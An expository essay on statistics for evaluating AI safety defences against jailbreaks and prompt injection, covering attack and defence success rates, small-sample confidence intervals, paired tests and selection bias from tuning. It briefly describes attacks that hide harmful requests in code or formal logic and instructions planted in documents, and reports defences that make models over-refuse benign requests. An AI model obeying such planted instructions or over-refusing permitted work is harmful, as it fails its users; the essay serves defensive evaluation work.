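# Cross-fitting and confirmatory confidence intervals for AI safety defences tested on few prompts

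## What is measured, and why so few prompts are left to measure it on

Language models sometimes produce text that their developers want them to withhold, such as instructions for building a weapon, or follow a command that an attacker has hidden in an email. A defence is anything developers add to a model to prevent these failures. It may be a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), a filter that blocks suspicious requests, or steering, which shifts the model's internal activations while it runs. To test a defence, researchers run the model with and without it on a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts written to provoke failures, and count how many occur.

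Researchers can measure how much a defence helps only on prompts that the undefended model fails, and there may be just a few dozen of these. They usually want to tune the defence on the same prompts, but its score on prompts used for tuning tends to be too high. There are two main statistical remedies. In held-out splitting, researchers choose the defence using one part of the prompts and score it once on the rest, with a confidence interval whose calculation they fixed beforehand (a confirmatory interval). In cross-fitting, they rotate the parts so that each prompt is used to score a defence chosen without it.

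### The rates

Suppose a benchmark has $N$ prompts. A judge, sometimes a person but more often another language model, decides whether each response counts as a failure. A setting is one fully specified version of a defence. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), for instance, steers at layer 14 of the network with strength 1.3, and layer 15 at the same strength would be a different setting. Let $y_i(s)=1$ if the model fails on prompt $i$ under setting $s$ and $0$ if it does not, and write $y_i(0)$ for the undefended model. The attack success rate is the share of all tested prompts on which the model fails:

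$$\text{ASR}(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i(s)$$

A vulnerable prompt is one with $y_i(0)=1$. Researchers find these by screening, which means running the undefended model on the whole benchmark first. If $V$ is the set of vulnerable prompts and $n$ is their number, the defence success rate is the share of them on which the defended model no longer fails:

$$\text{DSR}(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in V}\bigl(1-y_i(s)\bigr)$$

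Take a benchmark of 200 prompts with 40 vulnerable ones. If a setting repairs 24 of the 40, its defence success rate is 60%.

Whether a prompt counts as vulnerable depends on the judge and on how many responses the researchers draw. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta. A judge model that scored the answers against a published rubric found no failures. When they drew 100 responses per request, the same judge found a failure on half of the requests, and a cruder judge, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, found one on every request. So the same model and requests give 0, 25 or 50 vulnerable prompts. The last figure is hard to trust because some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. Repetition alone can have a large effect.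 A request with a 1% chance of failure per attempt has about a 60% chance of at least one failure in 90 independent attempts.

### What the defence success rate leaves out

The defence success rate ignores the $N-n$ prompts that the undefended model already handled safely, and a defence can break some of those. Let $b(s)$ be the share of them that fail under setting $s$. Then

$$\text{ASR}(s)=\text{ASR}(0)\,[1-\text{DSR}(s)]+[1-\text{ASR}(0)]\,b(s)$$

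In the example, a setting that repairs 24 of the 40 vulnerable prompts and breaks none of the other 160 lowers the attack success rate from 20% to 8%. If it breaks 8 of those 160, the attack success rate is 12%, but the defence success rate is still 60%.

This seems to happen, although the published cases are small. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, one automated attack on the model Mistral-7B succeeded on 95% of prompts without a defence and on 98% with CAST, a method that steers only when a detector fires. A second attack went from 68% to 72% under another gated defence. Each rate comes from 40 prompts, so these are net increases of one and two failures, which chance could easily produce. CAST also backfired slightly in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), where attack success rose from 97.5% to 100%. At 100%, every vulnerable prompt still fails, and every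 other prompt now fails too. The defence success rate is correctly zero, but it doesn't show that the defence made things worse.

The attack success rate also leaves out harmless requests. As Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) write in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that, on Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety number in their grid refused 74–100% of matched benign requests. A defence can also make a model less useful without causing refusals. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) planted instruction-like sentences in documents that a model had to translate, edit or search. A secure model must not obey the sentence, but a faithful translation still has to contain it. Two Llama models trained with a defence called SecAlign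 resisted 99.3% of the planted instructions, up from about half. Their fidelity, the share of cases in which they did not simply drop the sentence, fell from 96.5% to 71.0% for the larger model and from 92.3% to 73.9% for the smaller. An attack success rate can't distinguish dropping the sentence from translating it, because both count as resisting the attack.

Defences can also harm performance on tasks that contain no attack. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), defences that rejected most attacks lost a lot of accuracy on ordinary tests of knowledge and mathematics. Some studies measure such side effects alongside attack success. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the share of empty responses and the quality of 10,000 summaries of emails that carried no attack. *The Safety Operator* (2026) defines an over-refusal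 rate.

A defence success rate should therefore be reported with the number of newly broken prompts (or the attack success rate on the full set, which includes them) and the refusal rate on benign requests. Vulnerable prompts are scarce, but there is plenty of data for these two additional measures, because newly broken prompts come from the large safe part of the benchmark and benign requests are easy to write and inexpensive to run.

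### Safer models leave fewer vulnerable prompts

The number of vulnerable prompts follows directly from the definitions:

$$n=N\times\text{ASR}(0)$$

Halving the undefended attack success rate halves the number of vulnerable prompts. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) ran the same 94 prompts on ten small open models. Four failed on 67, 59, 32 and 29 prompts. The other six failed on none, so the set can't be used to measure any defence on them. The MLCommons benchmark has 264 prompts, and the eight systems that Maple and colleagues tested gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of them on average before any jailbreak. That is about 29 vulnerable prompts per system, or an average of fewer than three in each of the eleven hazard categories. Under attack the rate was 18.65%, or about 49 prompts per attack technique.

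Zhang and colleagues encountered a baseline of zero when they tested ECSO, a defence in which the model checks its own answer and, if it finds harm, writes a new one without looking at the attached image. One of their attacks hides the request inside a piece of code for the model to complete. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a blank image attached, this attack succeeded on 0 of 100 prompts without ECSO and on 0 of 100 with it. The defence success rate is then 0/0, which is undefined. The defended score of 0% is no evidence for the defence, since a content filter run by the model's vendor had already reduced the baseline to zero. Zhang and colleagues marked the cell as saturated and left it out of their analysis. On the same model, an attack that rewrites requests as formal logic succeeded on 41 of 100 prompts without ECSO and 30 with it, so a defence success rate could be calculated. A baseline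 just above zero is little better than zero. Another of their models failed on 3% of prompts in one condition and 6% in another. With three vulnerable prompts, a defence success rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so they reported the number of requests the filters blocked instead of that rate.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the usual safety datasets can't support reliable comparisons between systems. Most contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use even smaller subsets (40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts in studies the paper cites), with little or no record of how they chose them. If a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

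They also retested a published claim. OpenAI had reported that its model o1 improved on existing models by refusing more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues read the counts off a figure and compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the two public datasets. On the harmful requests, o1 was right on 274 of 313 and Claude on 247, a clear difference ($p\approx0.004$). On the harmless ones, the counts were 232 and 222 of 250, which is compatible with chance ($p\approx0.12$), so the public data do not establish both improvements. When they used human judgments in place of the automated judge, the difference on harmful requests was also compatible with chance (92% against 90%, $p\approx0.38$). They stress that OpenAI's larger internal datasets still support the overall finding. Their test treats the two models' answers as independent samples, although both models answered the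 same prompts, and a paired test on the individual results might have been more sensitive. I think the basic point still holds, because a gap of ten prompts in 250 is small.

The same paper also gives reasons to use small sets. A strong automated attack can need hundreds of thousands of model runs for a single prompt, so researchers without much computing power cannot run large benchmarks. Fifty prompts are also enough to show a very large effect, such as a defence that cuts failures from 95% to 5%, but they are less useful for choosing among a dozen similar settings.

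Beyer and colleagues count whole datasets. A defence success rate uses only the vulnerable part, so the position of anyone testing a defence is worse than their figures suggest:

| Dataset | Harmful prompts | Vulnerable if 20% fail | Vulnerable if 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 104 | 26 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 63 | 16 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 20 | 5 |

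A bigger benchmark adds vulnerable prompts only in proportion to the undefended model's failure rate. To collect 150 vulnerable prompts, a team must screen about 750 prompts if that rate is 20% and about 3,000 if it is 5%. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) screened 800 candidates in each of six splits and worked with 108 to 129 prompts per split that had drawn harmful compliance, all of which were used to build the interventions.

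### What a confidence interval covers

A result of 24 in 40 is a fact about 40 prompts, and readers usually want to know how the defence would do on others like them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out what that step requires. An observed attack success rate is an estimate. The estimand, the exact quantity that it is meant to estimate, is a probability of failure over some distribution of harmful prompts, and researchers have to specify that distribution along with the conditions of the attack and the criterion for success. Carried over to a defence, the estimand is

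$$\theta(s)=P\bigl(Y(s)=0\mid Y(0)=1\bigr)$$

where $Y(s)$ and $Y(0)$ are the outcomes on a newly drawn prompt. In words, it is the probability that setting $s$ prevents a failure, given that the undefended model would fail.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a rule whose coverage should be at least 95%, or close to it. Coverage is the share of intervals that would contain $\theta(s)$ if many teams each drew fresh vulnerable prompts from the same population and applied the same rule. A single team can't tell whether its own interval contains $\theta(s)$. Coverage depends on the whole procedure, including how the team chose $s$. If a team tries twelve settings and computes an ordinary interval for the best one, the coverage can be well below 95%.

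Published confidence intervals cover different sources of variation. Those in *Membrane* (2026) come from a single pass over 320 harmful and 320 benign prompts, so they cover the uncertainty from sampling prompts but not the variation between runs. The intervals in *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) also cover variation across test cases, but only for the models that were trained, not for new training runs or other model families. The test intervals in *The Safety Operator*, by contrast, come from five repeated generations on a fixed set of prompts, so they would stay narrow even if another set of prompts gave quite different results.

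Real users and attackers may also write quite different prompts from those in the benchmarks. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) scores its defence on prompts that were not used to fit it, but both sets come from the same benchmarks, so the paper claims generalisation only within the suite. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the true uncertainty about real-world robustness is probably much larger than a binomial interval suggests, and no formula applied to benchmark prompts can account for the difference.

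### Twelve settings and 40 prompts

In the example, a team screens 200 prompts, with one response each and a fixed judge, and finds 40 vulnerable. It has 12 candidate settings, say four layers at three steering strengths. Unknown to the team, every setting has a true defence success rate of 0.6, and outcomes are independent across prompts and across settings. Real settings would differ somewhat in quality and tend to succeed on the same prompts. The example leaves out both complications so that any difference between the observed scores is due to chance.

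Each setting repairs 24 of the 40 prompts on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40\times0.6\times0.4}\approx3.1$ prompts, so scores of 21 (53%) and 27 (68%) are both unremarkable.

The team needs its 40 prompts for both tuning and scoring, but 40 are too few even for tuning alone. If one setting truly succeeded on 70% of vulnerable prompts and another on 60%, the difference between their observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the true 10-point gap. Splitting the prompts in the same proportions as *Safety Direction Adapter*, about 60% for fitting and 40% for scoring, would leave 24 for tuning and 16 for scoring, and the standard deviation of the final rate would grow from about 8 points to about 12.

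Using all 40 prompts for both jobs avoids that loss, but the best-scoring of the twelve settings will then almost certainly score above 60%, even though no setting's true rate is higher than that. *CounterSteer* (2026), which tests a steering defence against injected instructions, reports a challenger configuration that dominated on the development data. The researchers rejected it after concluding that its lead came from selection on the same attack distribution they had used for tuning.

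## Confidence intervals for a small number of successes

Suppose a team has settled on one defence before running it on any of its $n$ vulnerable prompts. Nobody has tuned anything on these prompts, so the observed success rate can differ from the true one only through sampling error, the luck of which prompts the team happened to draw. Since there is only one setting, write its true success rate $\theta(s)$ simply as $\theta$. If the prompts are independent draws from one population and the judge makes no mistakes (related prompts and judge errors break this model), the number of successes $X$ follows a binomial distribution:

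$$P(X=x)=\binom{n}{x}\theta^{x}(1-\theta)^{n-x}$$

Some prompts may be harder than others. The formula still holds, with $\theta$ as the average over the population.

The natural estimate of $\theta$ is $\hat\theta=x/n$. Statisticians have proposed many rules for computing an interval from $x$ and $n$, and the choice can matter with a few dozen prompts, especially when nearly every prompt is a success.

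### Five ways to compute the interval

The Wald interval is the one in most introductory courses. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results is approximately normal, so about 95% of estimates fall within $z=1.96$ standard errors of $\theta$. The standard error is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$, which depends on the unknown $\theta$. The Wald formula puts the estimate in its place:

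$$\hat\theta\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}$$

The Wilson interval starts from the same normal approximation but keeps $\theta$ in the standard error. It consists of every value of $\theta$ that satisfies

$$|\hat\theta-\theta|\le z\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $\theta$, and its two roots are the limits:

$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\pm\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

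The interval's centre is the success rate after adding about 1.9 imaginary successes and 1.9 imaginary failures, so it lies a little closer to one half than $\hat\theta$ does.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself, with no normal approximation. For each candidate $\theta$, one calculates how probable a result at least as high as $x$ would be, and how probable a result at least as low. The interval keeps the candidates for which both probabilities are at least 2.5%. Its limits therefore solve

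$$P(X\ge x\mid\theta_L)=0.025,\qquad P(X\le x\mid\theta_U)=0.025$$

Its coverage can never fall below 95%, whatever $\theta$ is, and for this reason statisticians call it exact.

A 95% Bayesian interval instead contains $\theta$ with 95% probability, given the data and a prior, which is a probability distribution that expresses what values of $\theta$ are plausible before seeing the data. A beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1, makes the calculation easy. With a Beta$(a,b)$ prior, the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta$(a+x,\,b+n-x)$, and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. The usual choice is Beta$(1,1)$, which treats all rates as equally plausible. The Jeffreys interval uses Beta$(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. A developer who believes in the defence could choose a more optimistic prior, but the reported result would then partly reflect that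 belief.

The percentile bootstrap computes a confidence interval by resampling instead of using a formula. It draws $n$ results at random, with replacement, from the $n$ observed results and records their success rate. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the recorded rates as the ends of the interval. For success-or-failure data, the simulation is unnecessary because the number of successes in each resample follows a binomial distribution with success probability $\hat\theta$.

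These are the 95% intervals for three possible results:

| Method | 12 of 20 | 24 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.385–0.815 | 0.448–0.752 | 1–1 |
| Wilson | 0.387–0.781 | 0.446–0.737 | 0.839–1 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.361–0.809 | 0.433–0.751 | 0.832–1 |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.384–0.782 | 0.445–0.737 | 0.839–0.999 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.400–0.800 | 0.450–0.750 | 1–1 |

For 24 successes in 40 prompts, the five methods give almost the same interval. All five intervals include 0.5, so a team with this result can't rule out that its defence fails on more than half of vulnerable prompts. It would need at least 27 successes in 40 to rule that out with the Wilson interval. Doubling the number of prompts from 20 to 40 narrows the Wilson interval only from 39 to 29 percentage points, because the width is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

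### Perfect scores and the rule of three

Two results in the last column of the table are absurd. When a defence succeeds on 20 of 20 prompts, its Wald interval has zero width, as if the team had proved that the defence never fails. This happens because $\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)$ is zero when $\hat\theta=1$, and the same is true at $\hat\theta=0$. The bootstrap interval also has zero width, since every resample of 20 successes contains 20 successes. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's $t$-distribution, a common small-sample correction, doesn't help because the standard error it multiplies is still zero.

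Wilson's formula avoids the problem. At $\hat\theta=1$ its condition becomes $(1-\theta)^2\le z^2\theta(1-\theta)/n$, which simplifies to $\theta\ge n/(n+z^2)$. For 20 prompts that is 0.839.

The Wald interval can also extend past 100% when the score is less than perfect. With 19 successes in 20 prompts, it runs from 85.4% to 104.6%. For 20 prompts, this happens with one, two or three failures.

There is a simple way to put a limit on the failure rate after a perfect score. If the true failure rate is $f$, the probability of no failures in $n$ prompts is $(1-f)^n$. The largest $f$ that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time satisfies $(1-f)^n=0.05$, so

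$$f=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ successes and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. For 20 prompts, the rule gives 15% and the exact calculation gives 13.9%. For 40 prompts, they give 7.5% and 7.2%.

The limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on each side, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 and the limit becomes about $3.7/n$. The table therefore gives a two-sided lower limit of 0.832 for 20 of 20, while the one-sided calculation gives 0.861. A report should state which it uses.

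The rule also gives the sample size needed for a target failure rate. To show that a defence fails on less than 1% of vulnerable prompts, a team needs to test it on about 300 of them and see no failures. If 20% of benchmark prompts are vulnerable, that means screening about 1,500.

### What simulations show

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. To measure coverage, they drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also had lower coverage than stated. The Wilson interval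 and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to their stated coverage at every size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The Bayesian interval did well partly because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution as the prior, which guarantees the right average coverage. The checks in which the prior was wrong are more informative. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with true rates clustered around one half, near the top or near the bottom of the range, and with rates fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. The wrong prior made the Bayesian intervals too wide in small samples, but their coverage generally did not fall below that of the Wald interval.

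The zero-width problem also occurs in real data. On a 20-question test of tool use, in which models had to spell out words with 26 single-letter tools, some Wald intervals had zero width and others extended beyond the possible range.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a larger comparison for evaluations of fewer than 100 items. For single success rates on pass-or-fail data, the simulations used twelve true rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. The average coverage of nominal 95% intervals was as follows:

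| Method | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 | Worst single case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.7% | 81.0% |

A small calculation explains the worst cases. Suppose the true rate is 98% and there are ten items. All ten succeed in 82% of datasets. In those datasets, the Wald interval shrinks to a single point at 100% and excludes the true rate, so its coverage is about 18%. The Bayesian interval contains 98% after a perfect score, but a single failure lowers its upper limit to 97.7%, so its coverage is about 82%.

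Arawjo also sampled small evaluations from large real benchmarks and treated each full benchmark's average as the truth. The Wald interval did better on these samples than on the synthetic data, with 84.9% coverage at 15 items and 94.9% at 100. This is probably because seven of the twelve synthetic rates are at most 10% or at least 90%, where the Wald interval performs worst. These extreme rates also help explain why its coverage on the synthetic data at 100 items was lower than in the simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, who spread their rates evenly.

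The two studies mostly agree on intervals for single success rates. Both recommend Wilson intervals and advise against Wald and bootstrap intervals. Bowyer and colleagues consider the Bayesian interval equally good. Arawjo found that the Jeffreys interval performed about as well as Wilson's but chose Wilson's because it is not Bayesian. Arawjo's accompanying software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. A team that sets aside 16 of its 40 vulnerable prompts for the final score only just meets that minimum.

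### Exact or approximate

Neither simulation study recommends Clopper–Pearson as the default, although it is the only one of the five methods with guaranteed coverage. The objection is that it overshoots. The number of successes must be a whole number, so no rule can achieve exactly 95% coverage for every $\theta$, and a rule that never goes below 95% has to be above it nearly everywhere. For 40 prompts, the binomial formula gives these coverages:

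| True success rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 94.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| 95% | 86.8% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| 99% | 33.1% | 93.9% | 99.2% |

Even the Wald interval is acceptable in the running example, where the true rate is 60%, but it fails for defences that nearly always work. The Wilson interval's coverage falls slightly below its nominal level when the true rate is 99%, and the dispute is mainly about whether a reader can accept such small shortfalls.

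Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calculated how much width the guarantee adds. On average, a Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than a Wilson interval by about $1/n$, and this excess is approximately independent of the true rate and the confidence level. The excess is 5 percentage points for 20 prompts and 2.5 for 40, close to the gaps in the first table (5.4 points for 12 of 20 and 2.8 for 24 of 40).

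The exact interval's extra width can also be expressed as extra prompts. Thulin gives a formula for the sample size at which the exact interval has a chosen expected width. For a true rate of 60% and an expected width of 20 percentage points, the formula gives 102 vulnerable prompts, or about 510 benchmark prompts if 20% are vulnerable. Without the $1/n$ excess, about 92 vulnerable prompts would be enough.

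Some regulators require exact intervals because they accept no risk of coverage below the stated level. Thulin adds that the binomial model often describes the data accurately, which makes an exact method more reasonable here than in problems where the model is only an approximation. That argument is weaker for benchmark prompts, which researchers rarely draw at random from a well-defined population. Shorter exact intervals have odd properties. With one of them, the 90% interval need not lie inside the 95% interval.

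The Wilson interval is a sensible default for describing how well a defence works. If a safety claim depends on the lower limit, setting that limit too high is a more serious error than setting it too low. In that case it seems reasonable to use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is two or three percentage points wider but guarantees at least the nominal coverage. A team should choose its method before it sees the result.

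### Two defences on the same prompts

Often the question is whether one defence is better than another. If a team runs both on the same prompts, the results come in pairs. Take two of the twelve settings, A and B, which the team picked for comparison before seeing any scores. Suppose A succeeds on 27 of the 40 vulnerable prompts and B on 21:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 18 | 9 | 27 |
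| A fails | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 21 | 19 | 40 |

On 28 prompts the two settings had the same outcome, and these prompts carry no information about which is better. The other 12 are discordant pairs: A alone succeeded on $b=9$ and B alone on $c=3$. If the two settings had the same true success rate, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 12 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 3:

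$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{b+c}=\frac{2(1+12+66+220)}{4096}=0.146$$

This $p$-value is too large to exclude chance at the usual 5% threshold. The exact test can't reach that threshold with fewer than six discordant pairs, even if all of them favour the same setting.

The mid-$p$ version of the test subtracts the probability of the observed split, here $220/4096=0.054$, from the exact $p$-value and gives 0.092. It is meant to correct the exact test for being too conservative, a weakness the Clopper–Pearson interval shares. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size, success rate and strength of pairing, using complete enumeration instead of random simulation. At a nominal level of 5%, the false-positive rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test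 and 3.5% for the mid-$p$ test. The mid-$p$ test's rate is not guaranteed to stay within 5%, but it never exceeded 5% in these combinations. The ordinary large-sample McNemar test averaged 4.3% but exceeded 5% in 29% of combinations, with a maximum of 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend never reporting the exact test, which goes further than most objections to Clopper–Pearson intervals.

A $p$-value doesn't show how large the difference is, so readers also need an interval. The estimated difference is $(b-c)/n=0.15$. A Wald interval for it would shrink to zero width if there were no discordant pairs. The Bonett–Price interval prevents this by adding one imaginary pair to each discordant cell. With $\tilde p_b=(b+1)/(n+2)$ and $\tilde p_c=(c+1)/(n+2)$, it is

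$$(\tilde p_b-\tilde p_c)\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_b+\tilde p_c-(\tilde p_b-\tilde p_c)^2}{n+2}}$$

For the example it runs from −0.03 to 0.31. With no discordant pairs among 40 prompts it would run from −0.07 to 0.07.

The two success rates alone do not determine any of these results. Here are three ways in which A could succeed on 27 prompts and B on 21:

| A alone succeeds | B alone succeeds | Exact $p$ | Mid-$p$ | Bonett–Price interval |
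|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.146 | 0.092 | −0.03 to 0.31 |
| 13 | 7 | 0.263 | 0.189 | −0.07 to 0.36 |

In the first row, B succeeds only on prompts where A also succeeds, and the evidence for A is fairly strong. In the last row, the overlap is about what two unrelated settings would produce, so pairing brings almost no benefit. A reader who has only the totals, 27 and 21, must treat the two sets of results as independent, which gives an interval much like the one in the last row. Researchers should therefore publish the number of discordant pairs in each direction, or the result for every prompt.

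The two simulation studies differ on which paired interval to use. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two sets of outcomes. It draws 10,000 combinations of two success rates and a correlation from the prior, then weights each combination by how well it fits the data. In their simulations, its intervals had better coverage in small samples than central-limit and bootstrap intervals, but Bowyer and colleagues did not test the Bonett–Price interval.

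Arawjo compared the Bonett–Price interval with the Bayesian method and prefers Bonett–Price. Its average coverage fell from 99.2% at 15 items to 96.7% at 100, and its lowest coverage in any single case was 91.7%. The Bayesian method's average fell from 98.6% to 95.7%, with a minimum of 89.0%. The gaps in coverage are small, and the Bayesian method detected real differences somewhat more often (24% of the time against 20%). The stronger evidence against the Bayesian method comes from Arawjo's comparison of tests, in which the false-positive rate of a Bayesian test for paired pass-or-fail data rose from 2.1% at 20 items to 9.4% at 100. Arawjo also reports that the method of Bowyer and colleagues deteriorates beyond about 125 items, probably because very few of the 10,000 random combinations still fit the data as more accumulate. With 40 prompts either method is defensible, but anyone can check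 the Bonett–Price interval by hand.

Arawjo recommends mid-$p$ for the test itself, as do Fagerland and colleagues. Even a good test is likely to detect only large differences with 40 pairs. Fagerland and colleagues found that, averaged over a range of success rates and strengths of pairing, the mid-$p$ test needed 57 pairs for a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 percentage points, and 104 for an 80% chance. For a difference of 25 points, 43 pairs gave an 80% chance.

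## How tuning and screening inflate the success rate

The intervals in the previous section do not apply when a team tunes a defence on its 40 vulnerable prompts and reports the best setting's score on the same prompts. That score is too high because the team chose the setting for its high score, an error statisticians call selection bias.

Screening can introduce another error earlier in the process. A model's responses vary from run to run, so some prompts count as vulnerable only because the undefended model happened to fail on them once. Many of these prompts will look repaired even if the defence does nothing. Holding back some prompts for the final score removes selection bias but doesn't affect the screening error.

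### The best of twelve equal settings

Take the 12 settings of the running example, each with a true success rate of 60%. Let $F(j)$ be the binomial probability that one setting repairs at most $j$ of the 40 prompts, and let $M$ be the highest of the 12 counts. $M$ is at most $j$ only if all 12 counts are, and the settings are independent, so

$$P(M\le j)=F(j)^{12}$$

The expected value of a count is the sum of the probabilities that it exceeds 0, 1, 2 and so on. Therefore

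$$E[M]=\sum_{j=0}^{39}\bigl[1-F(j)^{12}\bigr]=28.95$$

The winning setting repairs about 29 of the 40 prompts on average, a success rate of 72.4%. Its true rate is still 60%, so the expected selection bias is about 12 percentage points. Picking the winner does no harm here, since all the settings are equally good. The only mistake is to report its score as an estimate of how it will do on other prompts.

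A normal approximation shows what the bias depends on. With $m$ equal settings and $n$ prompts,

$$\frac{E[M]}{n}\approx\theta+c_m\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

where $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 draws it is 1.63, which gives 72.6%, close to the exact answer. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. It would be about 18 points with 20 prompts and 4 points with 400.

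An ordinary confidence interval around the winner doesn't correct for this. The Wilson interval for 30 successes in 40 starts at 59.8%, just low enough to include the true rate, and the interval for 31 starts at 62.5%. So the winner's interval misses the truth whenever the winner scores 31 or more. A single setting does that only 1.6% of the time, but there are 12 of them:

$$P(M\ge31)=1-(1-0.0156)^{12}=0.172$$

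The interval misses about 17% of the time, always by being too high. The Clopper–Pearson interval also excludes 60% starting at 31 successes, so it misses equally often. Its guarantee applies only to a setting chosen without looking at the data. The Wald interval excludes 60% starting at 30 successes and misses 35% of the time.

The same calculation for other numbers of settings gives:

| Equal settings tried | Expected score of the best | Wilson interval misses 60% |
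|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 66.5% | 4.6% |
| 12 | 72.4% | 17.2% |
| 50 | 76.9% | 54.4% |
| 220 | 80.6% | 96.8% |

With three settings, the interval's coverage is still above 95%, even though the score is more than six points too high on average. The best of three settings almost never scores far below 60%, so the interval rarely misses on the low side, which offsets the additional misses on the high side. An interval with acceptable coverage can therefore be centred on a badly biased estimate.

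These figures describe an unfavourable case because the example assumes that the settings' outcomes are independent and their true success rates are equal. When settings tend to succeed on the same prompts, their scores differ less by chance. Under the normal approximation, a correlation of 0.5 between the outcomes of any two settings reduces the bias for 12 settings from about 12.6 points to 8.9. Differences in quality can also reduce the bias. If one setting truly succeeded on 90% of prompts and the others on 60%, it would almost always be selected, and its score would be nearly unbiased.

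*Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on models that predict the properties of chemicals, similarly notes that selection bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models. However, scores from 40 pass-or-fail prompts are unstable, each with a standard deviation of nearly 8 points. The table shows a noticeable bias with only three settings.

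Settings can also be hard to count. A team that reads the failures, rewrites its system prompt and tests again has added a setting, even if it kept no record of the old prompt.

### Fitting is selection over a much larger set

Many defences are fitted to prompts rather than picked from a list. Researchers often compute a steering vector as the difference between a model's average activations on two groups of prompts, or train a classifier on the activations to detect harmful requests. Different prompts would produce a different vector or classifier. Fitting is still selection, but the candidates are all the vectors or classifiers that the method could have produced.

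A linear classifier shows how large that set can be. It draws a flat boundary through the space of activations, which typically has thousands of dimensions. When there are more dimensions than prompts, such a boundary can almost always separate the prompts perfectly, whatever their labels. Forty prompts can be labelled in $2^{40}$ ways, or about a trillion. A team that assigned the labels by tossing a coin could still find a classifier with a perfect score on those 40 prompts, but that classifier would be right only half the time on new prompts.

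Genetics researchers encountered this problem early because they often had a few dozen patients and thousands of gene measurements for each. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* describes the resubstitution estimate, in which researchers build a classifier from all their samples and count its errors on the same samples. The paper calls this estimate invalid, though commonly used. Researchers who use every sample to build the classifier have no independent data left to measure its error.

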